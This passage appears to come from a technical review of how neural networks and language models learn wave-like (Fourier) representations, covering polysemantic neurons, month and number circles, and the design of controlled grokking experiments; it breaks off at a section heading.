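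Even so, capacity theory can't explain single-frequency neurons, because it describes directions rather than individual neurons. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features, each represented by its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, yet the directions stay at right angles and no information is lost. In the network Scherlis and colleagues analysed, such a rotation doesn't change the output. Elhage and colleagues argue that features tend to line up with neurons only when something in the architecture makes the neurons' axes special, such as an activation function that acts on each neuron separately. They add that this encourages alignment but doesn't guarantee it.

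### Mixed neurons with room to spare

*Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2023) describes one way neurons can become polysemantic in a network with at least as many neurons as features. This network also restores a list of features, but each training example has exactly one active feature, and a penalty on hidden activity discourages the network from using many neurons at once.

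A feature starts out spread over all the neurons with random weights. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until a single neuron represents the feature.

One neuron can come to represent two features. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them usually disappears from that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output separates the features, so the overlap is harmless and persists.

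With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1 in m chance of starting out strongest in the same neuron. There are about n²/2 pairs, and half of the overlaps have opposite signs, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up mixed. For 100 features, that is 25 mixed neurons out of 100, or 2.5 out of 1,000. The expected number falls well below one only when there are about n² neurons, or 10,000 in this example. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks of different widths and found that the number of mixed neurons followed this pattern.

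*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result for sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a language model's activity into separate features. With at least n² neurons, random initialization very probably gives every feature a neuron that matches it strongly and matches no other feature nearly as well. The proof relies on this initial match to show that training then aligns the neuron with its feature.

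Modular addition seems to avoid this problem because frequencies compete within each neuron. In the network of He and colleagues, each neuron ends up with one frequency, though dozens of neurons can share the same frequency. In the network of Lecomte and colleagues, neurons instead compete for each feature, so each feature ends up with one neuron, which can also have other features.

Another difference is that features never occur together in Lecomte and colleagues' training data, whereas every input in modular addition contains all the frequencies. A neuron that mixed two frequencies would therefore produce unwanted products each time it was active. A commenter on Lecomte and colleagues' post predicted that mixed neurons would become much rarer, and might disappear, if features often occurred together. The researchers agreed that this was worth testing, but replied that unrelated features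 seldom coincide in practice.

The n² rule doesn't carry over either. Swaroop's networks for p = 97 in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* had 256 neurons for 48 frequencies, far fewer than 48² = 2,304. With clean labels, most of their neurons still developed a clear dominant frequency.

### How many neurons the waves need

Swaroop also built networks for p = 97 by hand to see how accuracy depends on width. Each neuron had one frequency and two random input phases, and its output phase was the sum of the two. The frequencies were spread evenly over the neurons. All the networks below had cosine output weights, and their input weights were either cosines or square waves.

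| Neurons | ReLU, square-wave inputs | ReLU, cosine inputs | Squaring, cosine inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.4% | 4.2% | 19.5% |
| 32 | 19.4% | 13.2% | 61.5% |
| 64 | 44.5% | 36.5% | 95.6% |
| 128 | 79.7% | 74.8% | 99.97% |
| 256 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 100% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |

A network with squaring activations and 64 neurons has only slightly more than one neuron per frequency, yet it gets nearly 96% of answers right. Random phases don't cancel the unwanted terms exactly, but the errors from many neurons mostly average out. A ReLU network needs about four times as many neurons for similar accuracy. In the best ReLU design, a single neuron's average contribution to the right answer's score is 0.3 times as large as its random variation. For the whole network, this ratio grows with the square root of the number of neurons, so it is about 2.4 for 64 neurons and 4.8 for 256.

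Trained networks do better than these figures suggest. The noise-free network that Swaroop rebuilt from its own frequencies and phases scored 99.9%. The same 256-neuron design with random phases scored 98.5%, making nearly 20 times as many errors. Training evidently found a better arrangement than chance would, perhaps by balancing the phases.

A trained network also doesn't use all its neurons. Swaroop scored each neuron by comparing the strength of its strongest frequency with the average across all frequencies. Random weights score 2 to 3 and a pure cosine would score 48. Most neurons scored above 7.5 and the rest below 5. Switching off all the low-scoring neurons changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average.

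The high-scoring neurons are only approximately "single-frequency". Their input weights are close to square waves, which have about 81% of their squared magnitude at the main frequency and the rest at odd multiples of it. These frequencies all belong to one repeating pattern, so their presence isn't a sign of polysemanticity. Square waves gave better accuracy than cosines in the hand-built ReLU networks, so they may simply suit ReLU.

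The 128-neuron networks that He and colleagues built by hand did badly with one frequency and almost perfectly with all 11. Their loss was 0.60 with two frequencies and 0.00000003 with eight.

Adding neurons at one frequency can't make up for missing frequencies, because the factor cos²(ω(x − y)/2) in a neuron's contribution to the output depends on its frequency but not on its phase. For any single frequency, this factor is below 0.005 for 46 of the 529 pairs, so 128 neurons with the same frequency are all weak on the same pairs, while neurons with a different frequency are weak on different ones.

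When He and colleagues restricted the phases instead, the loss didn't fall steadily as the range widened:

| Share of the circle that the phases cover | Loss | Uncancelled part of the doubled phase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.82 | 76% |
| 40% | 0.002 | 23% |
| 60% | 0.000000001 | 16% |
| 80% | 0.0000004 | 19% |
| 100% | 0.000000000000007 | 0% |

The last column, calculated from the formula for one neuron's vote, explains the odd result at 80%. The largest unwanted term depends on twice the input phase. If the input phases cover exactly half the circle, the doubled phases cover all of it and the term cancels out. A range of 60% is closer to half than 80% is, so less of the term remains.

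Every hand-built neuron had just one frequency, so these experiments show how many single-frequency neurons are enough, but not whether neurons that mix frequencies would do better in a very narrow network.

### Adding more skills

One way to use the spare capacity is to train a network on several operations at once. In theory, addition and subtraction should combine easily, because squaring produces a wave that depends on x − y as well as one that depends on x + y. A single-frequency neuron therefore computes something useful for both operations, and the network only has to select the right wave for each.

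In *Interpreting Grokked Transformers in Complex Modular Arithmetic*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 97. An extra token between the two numbers indicated the operation. The network eventually generalised on all three operations, most slowly on multiplication. But it needed more than 30% of the pairs to train on, although 30% had been enough for each operation alone.

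They suggest that the operations' different Fourier patterns conflict. Networks trained only on addition or subtraction had a few strong frequencies in their embeddings, whereas a network trained on multiplication used all frequencies about equally, mostly as cosines. The network trained on the mixture showed signs of all these patterns.

The multiplication pattern may be simpler than it looks. Power and colleagues pointed out that multiplication modulo a prime is the same task as addition with the numbers reordered. For p = 5, the new order is 1, 2, 4, 3, where each number is twice the one before it (modulo 5). A wave that alternates between 1 and −1 in this order gives the symbols 0 to 4 the weights 0, 1, −1, −1 and 1. In the usual order, these weights contain both frequencies as pure cosines, each with a magnitude of 0.89. A neuron with a single wave in the reordered numbers could therefore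 appear to use every frequency equally. Furuta and colleagues say they can't give a closed-form algorithm for multiplication, and they measured the frequencies only in the usual order.

Their experiments with reused parts fit this reading. They froze the embedding from a network trained on one operation and reused it in a network learning another. Embeddings from addition helped with subtraction but hindered multiplication. When they instead reused the rest of the transformer, the parts trained on addition sped up learning multiplication, and vice versa. We would expect this if the two operations need the numbers in different orders but can then use similar calculations. Reusing the transformer from subtraction did not help with any operation, even subtraction itself, so the calculation doesn't always transfer.

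Training on some combinations of tasks helps a network learn an operation that it struggles to learn alone. A network trained only on a² + ab + b² needed 80% of the pairs to generalise, and with 30% it reached a test accuracy of 34%. Training it on a² + b² and (a + b)² as well helped it generalise. Adding (a + b)³ to the training for a³ + ab also improved accuracy, but accuracy levelled off below 100%.

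*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) measured how training on extra tasks changes the network size required. Its tasks included finding the maximum, minimum or median of some numbers and adding them modulo 26. Training on compatible tasks together reduced the size needed by a factor of two to seven. The paper's explanation is that networks learn properties of the numbers, such as their order, from easier tasks, and that these properties also help with harder ones. Joint training did not help when the researchers shuffled addition so that it no longer followed this number structure. Pairing hard tasks that shared no building blocks often increased the size needed.

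The number of skills a network learns doesn't reliably indicate how much spare capacity it has. A second skill may need little extra capacity if it uses the same waves as the first, but if it uses different waves, the two compete for the same weights.

Neither set of experiments shows whether individual neurons handle both addition and multiplication. Furuta and colleagues measured the frequencies of whole layers, and a layer in which some neurons handled addition and others handled multiplication could look the same as one in which every neuron did both. Telling these cases apart would require examining each neuron's weights in the usual order and again in the order that suits multiplication.

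### Capacity or competition

Lecomte and colleagues' result is evidence that spare capacity alone does not produce clean neurons. Their networks had enough neurons to give each feature its own, but training still produced neurons that mixed features. Memana's frozen neuron is similar evidence from modular addition, since having many neighbouring neurons does not help a neuron that never settles on a frequency.

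Competition can also produce single-frequency neurons when a network has little spare capacity. In the p = 20 experiment of Kunin and colleagues, the neurons separated by frequency even though there were just enough of them for the construction. The uneven strengths of the three frequencies may have made this separation easier.

The growth equations also support this, because they don't include the number of neurons. Width affects only how long the small-score approximation holds. The error bound from He and colleagues grows with the number of neurons, because more neurons produce larger scores. A wider network therefore needs smaller starting weights for the proof to apply, so spare neurons are, if anything, a slight disadvantage at this stage.

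Capacity matters more later in training, when the neurons affect one another through the network's errors. McCracken and colleagues found more secondary frequencies in narrower networks, which suggests that these frequencies compensate for a shortage of neurons. In a wide network, other neurons can supply the missing frequencies and phases, so a secondary frequency adds little and weight decay can remove it. The removal of idle neurons depends even more directly on spare capacity, because a network that needs all its neurons has no idle ones to remove.

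This evidence suggests that competition makes neurons specialise and that spare capacity helps keep them clean. The effect of having a single skill is less certain. It should discourage sharing by keeping every wave in constant use, but the experiments with several skills changed the operations and the amount of training data needed as well as the demand on capacity.

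## Months, numbers and other periodic concepts in language

Language models represent months and numbers with waves, although they train on ordinary text rather than tables of sums. If waves come from symmetry in the data, as the third view holds, the statistics of that text should predict which waves appear and how strongly. Months are the best-studied case.

### From intervals between months to a circle

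Karkada and colleagues start from how often two words occur near each other in Wikipedia. Let P(i, j) be the probability of finding words i and j together within a window of 16 words, and let P(i) and P(j) be the probabilities of the separate words. Their measure of association is

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

The measure is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 0.67 if they occur together twice that often, and −2 if they never do. Since the measure is relative to chance, a pair does not score higher just because its words are common.

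Word-embedding models such as word2vec in effect learn vectors whose dot products match M. The best vectors come from the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the shape the months form depends on the eigenvectors of the part of M that covers the months.

If the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, each month's row in M is the previous month's row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are the Fourier modes, as they are for the shift matrices in modular addition. The main proposition of Karkada and colleagues follows from this. If x is the number of the month, its vector is proportional to

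[√λ₁ cos(30°x), √λ₁ sin(30°x), √λ₂ cos(60°x), √λ₂ sin(60°x), …]

Here λₖ is the strength of frequency k in the graph of association against interval. The first two entries place the months on a circle, 30° apart. The next two complete two cycles per year and bend the circle into a saddle shape.

### How the corpus ranks the frequencies

In Wikipedia, the association between two months falls off roughly exponentially as the interval grows. For that profile, Karkada and colleagues derive the height of the wave with n cycles per year, up to a common factor:

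aₙ = √[2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)]

The parameter σ measures how slowly the association fades, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, the first wave has a power (squared height) of 2/(1 + π²) = 0.184, about 3.7 times the second wave's 2/(1 + 4π²) = 0.049.

The formula is exact only in the limit of many evenly spaced words. Summing the same profile over exactly twelve months gives slightly different values:

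| Cycles per year | Relative power, many-word formula | Relative power, twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Here the ranking of the frequencies comes from the text, and the sine and cosine of the lowest frequency account for about 61% of the variation among the twelve months. With one-hot tokens, every entry would be 1, so no frequency would rank above another.

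The value σ = 1 is only an illustration. The first wave, which is the slowest, always has the most power, but sometimes not by much. If the association faded within a month (σ = 1/6), the first wave would have only 1.6 times the power of the second. Under the formula, this ratio is never above 4.

The ranking of the eigenvalues is also more dependable than their ratios. The exponential curve fits the Wikipedia data well except where a month is paired with itself. Changing these entries by the same amount changes every eigenvalue by that amount, which preserves their order but not their ratios. Karkada and colleagues say they usually can't predict the absolute heights of the waves, although the relative heights appear to be right.

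They also tested the theory on calendar dates and historical years. When they treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates followed the predicted curves. Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. The word embeddings follow this curve but have kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that the years are no longer interchangeable. "May" causes a similar problem among the months because it has another meaning. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, the distortion faded once the prompt made clear that the word was a month.

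### Removing the pairs of months

If the circle depended only on how often months occur together, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but in the experiment they set the association between every pair of months to zero in the table of statistics and left everything else unchanged. This removes slightly less information, since deleting whole sentences would also remove some of the links between months and other words.

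The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors closely matched the associations the researchers had removed.

The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so words like these indicate which months are close together. The researchers still got a circle when they built embeddings from only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with no direct links between months. When they replaced the seasonal words with the words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order.

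The test works only because the embeddings are compressed. Vectors with as many entries as the vocabulary has words, about 25,000, could reproduce the edited table, including its zeros. Vectors with 1,000 entries can keep only the strongest patterns. One of these is the yearly cycle, which many words share, so editing 144 table entries barely affects it. In modular addition, no other words share the numbers' cycle, because each number appears only with another number from the same table.

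### How close the symmetry is

Storan and colleagues measured how closely the months obey the symmetry in text8, a 17-million-token extract of Wikipedia. They replaced the association between each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same interval apart. These averages explained 87% of the variation in the original values (R² = 0.87).

They then compared the months' embeddings with the predicted circles. The average cosine similarity per month over the first four components was 0.96, and 0.35 with shuffled labels. In the first plane, neighbouring months were typically 31° apart, close to the ideal 30°. In the second they were 66° apart, where the ideal is 60°, so the weaker wave fits less well.

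The 24 major and minor triads, which are the basic three-note chords, have a more complicated symmetry. Transposition moves a chord up or down, and inversion reflects it, turning major into minor. Together these operations form a group in which the order of operations matters. If the chord statistics in Bach's 371 chorales obeyed this symmetry perfectly, 19 numbers would describe all 300 associations between chords. The 19 averages gave an R² of 0.822, and none of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords came close. The predicted positions in the leading plane matched the embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

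The chords also show that the slowest wave isn't always the strongest. The strongest wave in the chorales completes five cycles over the twelve notes in order of pitch. Two chords a fifth apart differ by seven semitones, which is 7 × 5 × 30° = 1,050° on this wave, or 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours on the circle, which musicians call the circle of fifths. A prime modulus makes all frequencies interchangeable, but in Bach's music a step of a fifth and a step of a semitone play very different roles, so one frequency is stronger in the statistics.

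These close matches are stronger evidence about the data than about training, because Storan and colleagues calculated their embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of the association matrix, as did Karkada and colleagues. If the matrix is nearly symmetric, its leading eigenvectors should be close to the predicted waves, provided their strengths are well separated. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, is a better test of trained networks. Its internal activity contains the same circle of fifths, with a similarity of 0.91, although the prediction used similarities measured in the model's own activity.

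The third case is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that large language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the data and argue that the sphere is only the first part of a larger pattern. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them, their embeddings should consist of spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The slowest harmonics give a sphere when plotted, and faster ones should follow in order. The reanalysis found this order in five of the seven models.

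The symmetry is less exact for periodic concepts in language. In Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, the angle between two objects predicted the similarity of their representations with an R² of 0.49. The predicted positions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 for the slowest harmonics and 0.73 for the next group.

To find the source of this pattern in text, Storan and colleagues selected four of 24 astronomy books, in which objects close together in the sky also tended to occur together in the text. The embeddings from these four matched the predicted sphere with a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled positions. Selecting books this way favours a positive result but doesn't guarantee that harmonics will appear. In text8, which has about 130 times as much text, the association between objects was almost unrelated to their positions. A language model may therefore get the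 relevant statistics from a small part of its training data.

### What models do with the circles

A model may have a circle of months without using it for calendar arithmetic. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then asked these models and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday:

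| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than chance on calendar arithmetic, so the circles can't have come from learning that arithmetic. We would expect this if they come from text statistics.

In the two larger models, the circles affect the answers. Engels and colleagues moved the internal activity for one day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of that activity with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activity. The models evidently read the starting day or month from the circle, but they might do the addition some other way.

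*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same mechanism for adding months as for ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. A network like those trained on modular addition would instead add two angles on a circle with twelve positions.

The model combines the month and the interval in layer 18, but a circular representation of the answer doesn't reliably appear until layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues then transplanted internal activity between prompts. When they moved the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they moved the activity for "six months after August" into an addition problem, it answered 14, or sometimes 114. Transplants in this direction produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over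 60% of cases and never produced a month.

The most telling cases are sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15, which both correspond to March. A circle with twelve positions would represent them identically, but Llama's activity in layer 18 differs between them, because transplanting it into an addition problem gives different numbers. When the model answered a month question wrongly, as with twenty months after October, 63% of the interventions still produced the correct sum (here 30). The model often went wrong in converting the sum to a month.

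This evidence comes from only one model and three kinds of question, but it is enough to show that a circular representation does not always mean the model is doing modular addition.

### Adding with waves or with heuristics

Llama's addition still involves waves, but their periods fit the decimal system. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that periodic components were critical to addition in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for the task. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three larger models without fine-tuning: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It describes the models as representing numbers as points on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

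On the circle of period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°. The number 27 is at 252° (after two full turns) and 8 is at 288°. Adding the angles gives 540°, or 180° after removing a full turn, which corresponds to the last digit of the answer, 35. Circles with other periods narrow down the answer further, much as several frequencies do in modular addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by replacing the models' activity for a number with the nearest point on the helix. This preserved most of the information the models needed for addition, even though the helix uses only nine functions of the number. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers to the end of the prompt, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

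The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. In three of six tasks, including integer division, the helix also captured less than a general-purpose summary of the same size, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied an overlapping set of models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and argue instead that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of suitable answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the answer is between 150 and 180. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for correct arithmetic, and an automatic procedure assigned 91% of them to at least one kind of heuristic.

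Nikankin and colleagues accept that the Fourier features are real but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. Some of the disagreement is about how to describe individual neurons. A neuron that responds to odd sums can be described as either a heuristic or a wave of period 2, but one that responds to a range of answers, such as 150 to 180, is harder to describe as a wave unless several periods are combined.

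The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B look more coordinated than an unordered collection. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the layer's addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron responds with one period and writes to the directions that represent that period.

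Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector pointing to the right answer for that period. Two of the neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model shifts probability to neighbouring answers.

### Why the periods are 2, 5 and 10

Karkada and colleagues' theory doesn't explain these periods by itself. If the association between two numbers depended only on the distance between them and faded smoothly as it grew, slow waves would dominate and 10 would not stand out. *Convergent Evolution* identifies two other sources: how often each number occurs in text and how numbers are written.

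It also distinguishes between embeddings whose Fourier transform has a spike and embeddings from which a simple linear classifier can read a number's remainder, such as its last digit. These properties are easy to confuse, but the first doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose multiples of ten are more common in text than their neighbours, and a model stores only how common each number is. Its representations would have a spike at period 10 but couldn't distinguish numbers ending in 3 from numbers ending in 7.

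To find out where each property comes from, the researchers trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on 10 billion tokens and altered the text in different ways. Every version produced nearly the same spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The classifier's score for the last digit, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, varied widely:

| Change to the training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
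| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77 |
| Sequences cut to 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45 |
| Sequences cut to two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 29 |
| Each number redrawn at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the third view. Redrawing the numbers removes every relation between a number and its context, yet the spikes remain. They come from the numbers' uneven frequencies. They can't come from symmetric associations, because M measures each pair relative to chance and so would not distinguish these numbers. But the usable last digit depends on associations, both with other words and with other numbers.

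The architecture also matters. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger signal at period 10 than the transformer, but its last-digit score stayed near zero until the researchers added connections that let information skip layers.

The number base has a separate effect when models learn addition directly. In models trained on six-digit addition in base 10, the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 became perfectly readable. In base 15, this happened for 3, 5 and 15. Base 16 produced spikes at arbitrary frequencies and no readable remainders. The paper's explanation is that 10 and 15 each split into two factors with no common divisor, so the network can solve the sum in smaller parts, but 16 does not split this way.

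When each number and answer fitted into one token, the results resembled those for one-hot modular addition. The frequencies depended on the random start and the training method. In one pair of runs that differed only in the random start, one model grokked and the other never generalised.

### Signs of competition, alignment and clean-up

Circles in embeddings are weak evidence of frequency competition. In the formula for months, the text sets the strength of each frequency, and none grows by suppressing another. The circle stands out because the lowest frequency is the strongest, but the others remain. In Nanda's transformer, by contrast, most frequencies had almost vanished by the end of training.

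The 28 neurons in Llama are the closest match to single-frequency neurons. Feucht and colleagues selected them by how strongly they write to the directions that hold the answer. A neuron with a mixture of periods could also have passed that test, so the selection doesn't explain why each has one period. But the study covers a finished model, so it doesn't show whether these neurons started with a mixture of periods before one became dominant. *Convergent Evolution* followed a transformer through training but tracked only periods 2, 5 and 10. All three grew smoothly, whereas evidence of competition would have to include periods that shrank or failed to grow.

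Feucht and colleagues showed that the combined output of a group of neurons points at the right answer, which comes close to testing phase alignment. This makes some coordination of phases likely, but neurons can produce a correct total without each being aligned. Llama's architecture also gives it another way to combine inputs, because each neuron multiplies two separate readings of its input, whereas a squaring neuron has to obtain the product from a single sum. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons take the month, day or hour from one reading and the interval from the other.

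Most of the evidence on clean-up is negative. Nikankin and colleagues asked whether the heuristics replace an earlier mechanism during training, and found that they already explained most of the model's arithmetic at early stages and gradually approached their final form. In *Convergent Evolution*, the readable remainders grew smoothly along with the spikes, without the sudden jump seen in grokking. Neither result rules out the gradual removal of memorised sums, because a smooth average can hide many small removals at different times. To detect them, researchers would need a measure of the remaining memorisation, such as Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss.

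## Testing one property at a time

A clean test would change one property of the task, hold the other five fixed, and measure competition, alignment and clean-up separately. Few experiments come close, because almost any change to modular addition alters several properties at once.

### Why one change is rarely only one

Scrambling the addition table removes its symmetry, but also removes the short rule. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on Latin squares, tables in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, as in modular addition. In 24 runs on randomly built squares with 97 symbols, the networks fitted their training pairs, but held-out accuracy ended below 0.14%, compared with about 1% for guessing.

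No other method could have done much better. If the training set holds 30% of the 9,409 entries, there are fewer than 4^9,409 ways to label the training entries, and a learner can produce only one completed table for each labeling. There are more than 13^9,409 Latin squares of this size, so a learner could recover only a tiny fraction of them. The failure therefore doesn't show how symmetry affects individual neurons.

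One control shuffles the names of the symbols separately for x, y and the answer. The table then looks just as irregular, but the task is unchanged for a network with one-hot inputs. In 30 runs by Gu and colleagues, every network memorised the training pairs and then generalised, with a median accuracy of 100%.

They also built tables that are only half regular. In one, each of 64 symbols stands for two digits from 0 to 7. The rule adds the first digits modulo 8 and looks up the second digits in a random 8 × 8 Latin square. This reduces the symmetry but keeps the rule short, since each of the 64 lookup entries applies to 64 of the 4,096 pairs. With 30% of the pairs used for training, median held-out accuracy was 23%, compared with 94% when the rule used addition for both digits.

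Too little data may explain part of that gap. In a similar table, where three binary digits of the symbol followed addition and the rest followed a random square, median accuracy rose from 2% at 20% coverage to 88% at 30% and 98.5% at 40%. So a test of symmetry needs enough coverage for the network to learn the irregular part too.

Changing a few entries of the addition table wouldn't isolate symmetry either, because training on a changed entry is the same as training on a fixed wrong label. The two differ only in which answer the researcher counts as right.

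Label noise has its own confound, which is that it reduces the number of correct examples. Researchers can avoid this by adding wrongly labelled pairs to a fixed set of correct ones, but the errors still disturb the gradient. In the theory of Wang and colleagues, the part of the gradient that builds waves is proportional to 1 − α, where α is the share of wrong labels. Dividing its square by their bound on the variance gives a rough signal-to-noise ratio for coverage ρ, up to a constant factor:

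ρ(1 − α)² / [(1 − ρ) + α]

At 80% coverage with 20% wrong labels, this is 1.28, the same as for a clean training set at 56% coverage. A network trained on the smaller clean set is therefore a reasonable control, because its early gradient should be about as noisy but it has no wrong labels to memorise.

A second task adds a skill, but it also takes up capacity and may differ in difficulty. Addition with shuffled names can serve as the second task, because it is exactly as hard as ordinary addition but needs waves in a different order. As a control, the network could receive two operation symbols that both mean ordinary addition. Training a network with half the neurons on one skill would show the effect of reduced capacity alone.

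Skewed sampling lowers effective coverage even if every pair stays in the training set. If pair i has weight wᵢ, a standard estimate of the effective number of pairs is

(w₁ + w₂ + …)² / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

For 400 pairs made from 25 symbols, symbol frequencies that follow Zipf's law would reduce the effective number of pairs to about 53. A gentler skew, with probabilities inversely proportional to the square root of rank, would leave about 245. The matching control shuffles the same weights among the pairs, which keeps the effective number unchanged without making any symbol systematically rare.

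The choice of training pairs also matters. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) describes specially constructed splits on which a feature-learning method without backpropagation failed to generalise. It learned only part of the regular structure that it learned from random splits. To compare levels of coverage, researchers should therefore use nested training sets, in which each larger set contains the smaller ones.

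Some combinations of properties are impossible. For example, in the two-dimensional algebras that Notsawo and colleagues mainly studied, an associative rule with an identity element is always commutative, so they couldn't vary those three properties independently. They also tested several rules of each type, which is a useful precaution because any single rule may have peculiarities.

### Measuring in the wrong basis

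Even a well-controlled experiment can miss periodic structure if the researcher looks for it with the inputs in the wrong order. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) tested this with 60 transformers trained on modular multiplication, 20 for each of p = 59, 97 and 113.

Sivasankar averaged each neuron's activity for every possible answer, then looked for waves in these averages with the answers in discrete-logarithm order, natural order and random orders. Discrete-logarithm order, such as 1, 2, 4, 3 for p = 5, turns multiplication into addition. The score measured how many neurons shared the same strongest frequency, with 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement.

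The table shows when the score reached 0.5 and stayed there for 500 steps in the 20 networks for p = 97:

| Order of the answers | Networks that reached the threshold | Networks that reached it before generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete-logarithm | 19 | 17 |
| Natural | 11 | 1 |
| Random | 7 | 0 |

All three rows describe the same activity in the same networks, but a researcher who used only the natural order would conclude that the neurons usually organise after generalisation, or never. Across the three primes, the discrete-logarithm order was the first to reach the threshold in 59 of 60 networks.

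A fixed threshold slightly favors the discrete-logarithm order, because untrained networks already score higher in that order. Sivasankar therefore also tested which order's score first rose by a set amount above its untrained level. The discrete-logarithm order was still first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime.

Some of the signal remains even in the wrong order. An artificial layer in which all neurons share one frequency scores 1.00 in discrete-logarithm order and has a median of 0.35 in natural order. A weak signal may therefore mean weak structure or a poor choice of order.

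A score may also use the right basis but leave out part of it. Sivasankar's score for the symmetries of a 16-sided polygon omitted the one-dimensional representations, which held about half of the relevant signal in the trained networks.

Researchers can derive the basis from the training table instead of choosing it by hand, as Wang and colleagues did for XOR. This works only when the table's matrices share a full set of eigenvectors. For irregular tables, a measure that doesn't depend on the basis is safer. Notsawo and colleagues make a similar distinction for multiplication rules, where the number of zero coefficients depends on the basis but the rank doesn't.

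### Changing only the learning rule

Changing the learning rule can also change the results, even when the task stays the same. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compares backpropagation using the Adam optimizer with deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the network's output towards the right answer and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity. The task is addition modulo 31, which has 15 frequencies. The paper counts how many of a network's strongest input frequencies must be kept to recover 95% of its test accuracy. The average was 6.7 with backpropagation and 9.3 with deep feedback control.

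Those two rules differ in several ways, so the researchers also made a single change to backpropagation. They gave every neuron in the first hidden layer a gradient of the same size, without changing its direction. The effective number of neurons in use in that layer rose from 154 to 254, out of 256. (This is calculated like the effective number of pairs, with the size of each neuron's output weights in place of wᵢ.) Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

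Under the modified rule, the average share of a neuron's input weights at its strongest frequency rose from 67% to 88%. But the network as a whole depended on more frequencies. Keeping only the top six gave 69% test accuracy, compared with 86% under the ordinary rule. Competition between frequencies became stronger within neurons but weaker across the network, so a single overall sparsity score could hide both changes.

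Other training choices can have large effects. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, grokked about four times as fast as those with ReLU on both addition and multiplication. McCracken and colleagues cite earlier work in which different training settings produced different methods of adding, sometimes within one network. An experiment on the task should therefore fix all these choices and then repeat its main comparisons with a second learning rule.

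### A worked design

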